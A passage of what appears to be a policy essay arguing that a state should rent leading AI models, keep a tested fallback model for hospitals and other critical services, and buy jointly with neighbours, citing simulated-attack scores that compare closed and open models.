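| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
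| Simulated attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get all of that capability. The gap was still large for a model that trailed by only about three months on general tests. The House committees' account of Zhipu's model suggests that open models had closed much of the gap by September. But a defender who finds a flaw two months after an attacker does is often too late.

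Hospital paperwork is different because once a model can draft an accurate discharge letter, a better one adds little, and a doctor has to check the letter anyway. Prescriptions fall in between, because a stronger model might catch a dangerous combination of drugs that a weaker one misses. The state can measure the difference by running both models on several thousand past cases and counting serious errors. It could then accept the weaker model for letters and bring in extra pharmacists to check prescriptions during a cutoff.

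The lag could also grow. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of open-weight models as the models become more dangerous. Leicht adds that if American companies keep their best models private, followers can no longer study or copy them. He concludes that a company that stays a few months behind would not solve the problem of dependence, because it would fall too far behind to help if Washington restricted foreign access to the best models, and importing those models would be better if Washington allowed it.

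That argument leaves out temporary interruptions, although Leicht allows for a shared fallback when he argues for imports. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, and a model several months old could have kept the hospitals working until the American one came back.

A sensible plan for the state is therefore to rent the best models it can get, spend around $100 million on a fallback, and test it regularly. The state should also join its neighbours in buying AI for critical services, which would make it possible for new suppliers to emerge later without committing the state to a $500 billion project. A joint laboratory would be worth its cost only if Washington withheld the best models from allies for years and those models proved much better at essential work.
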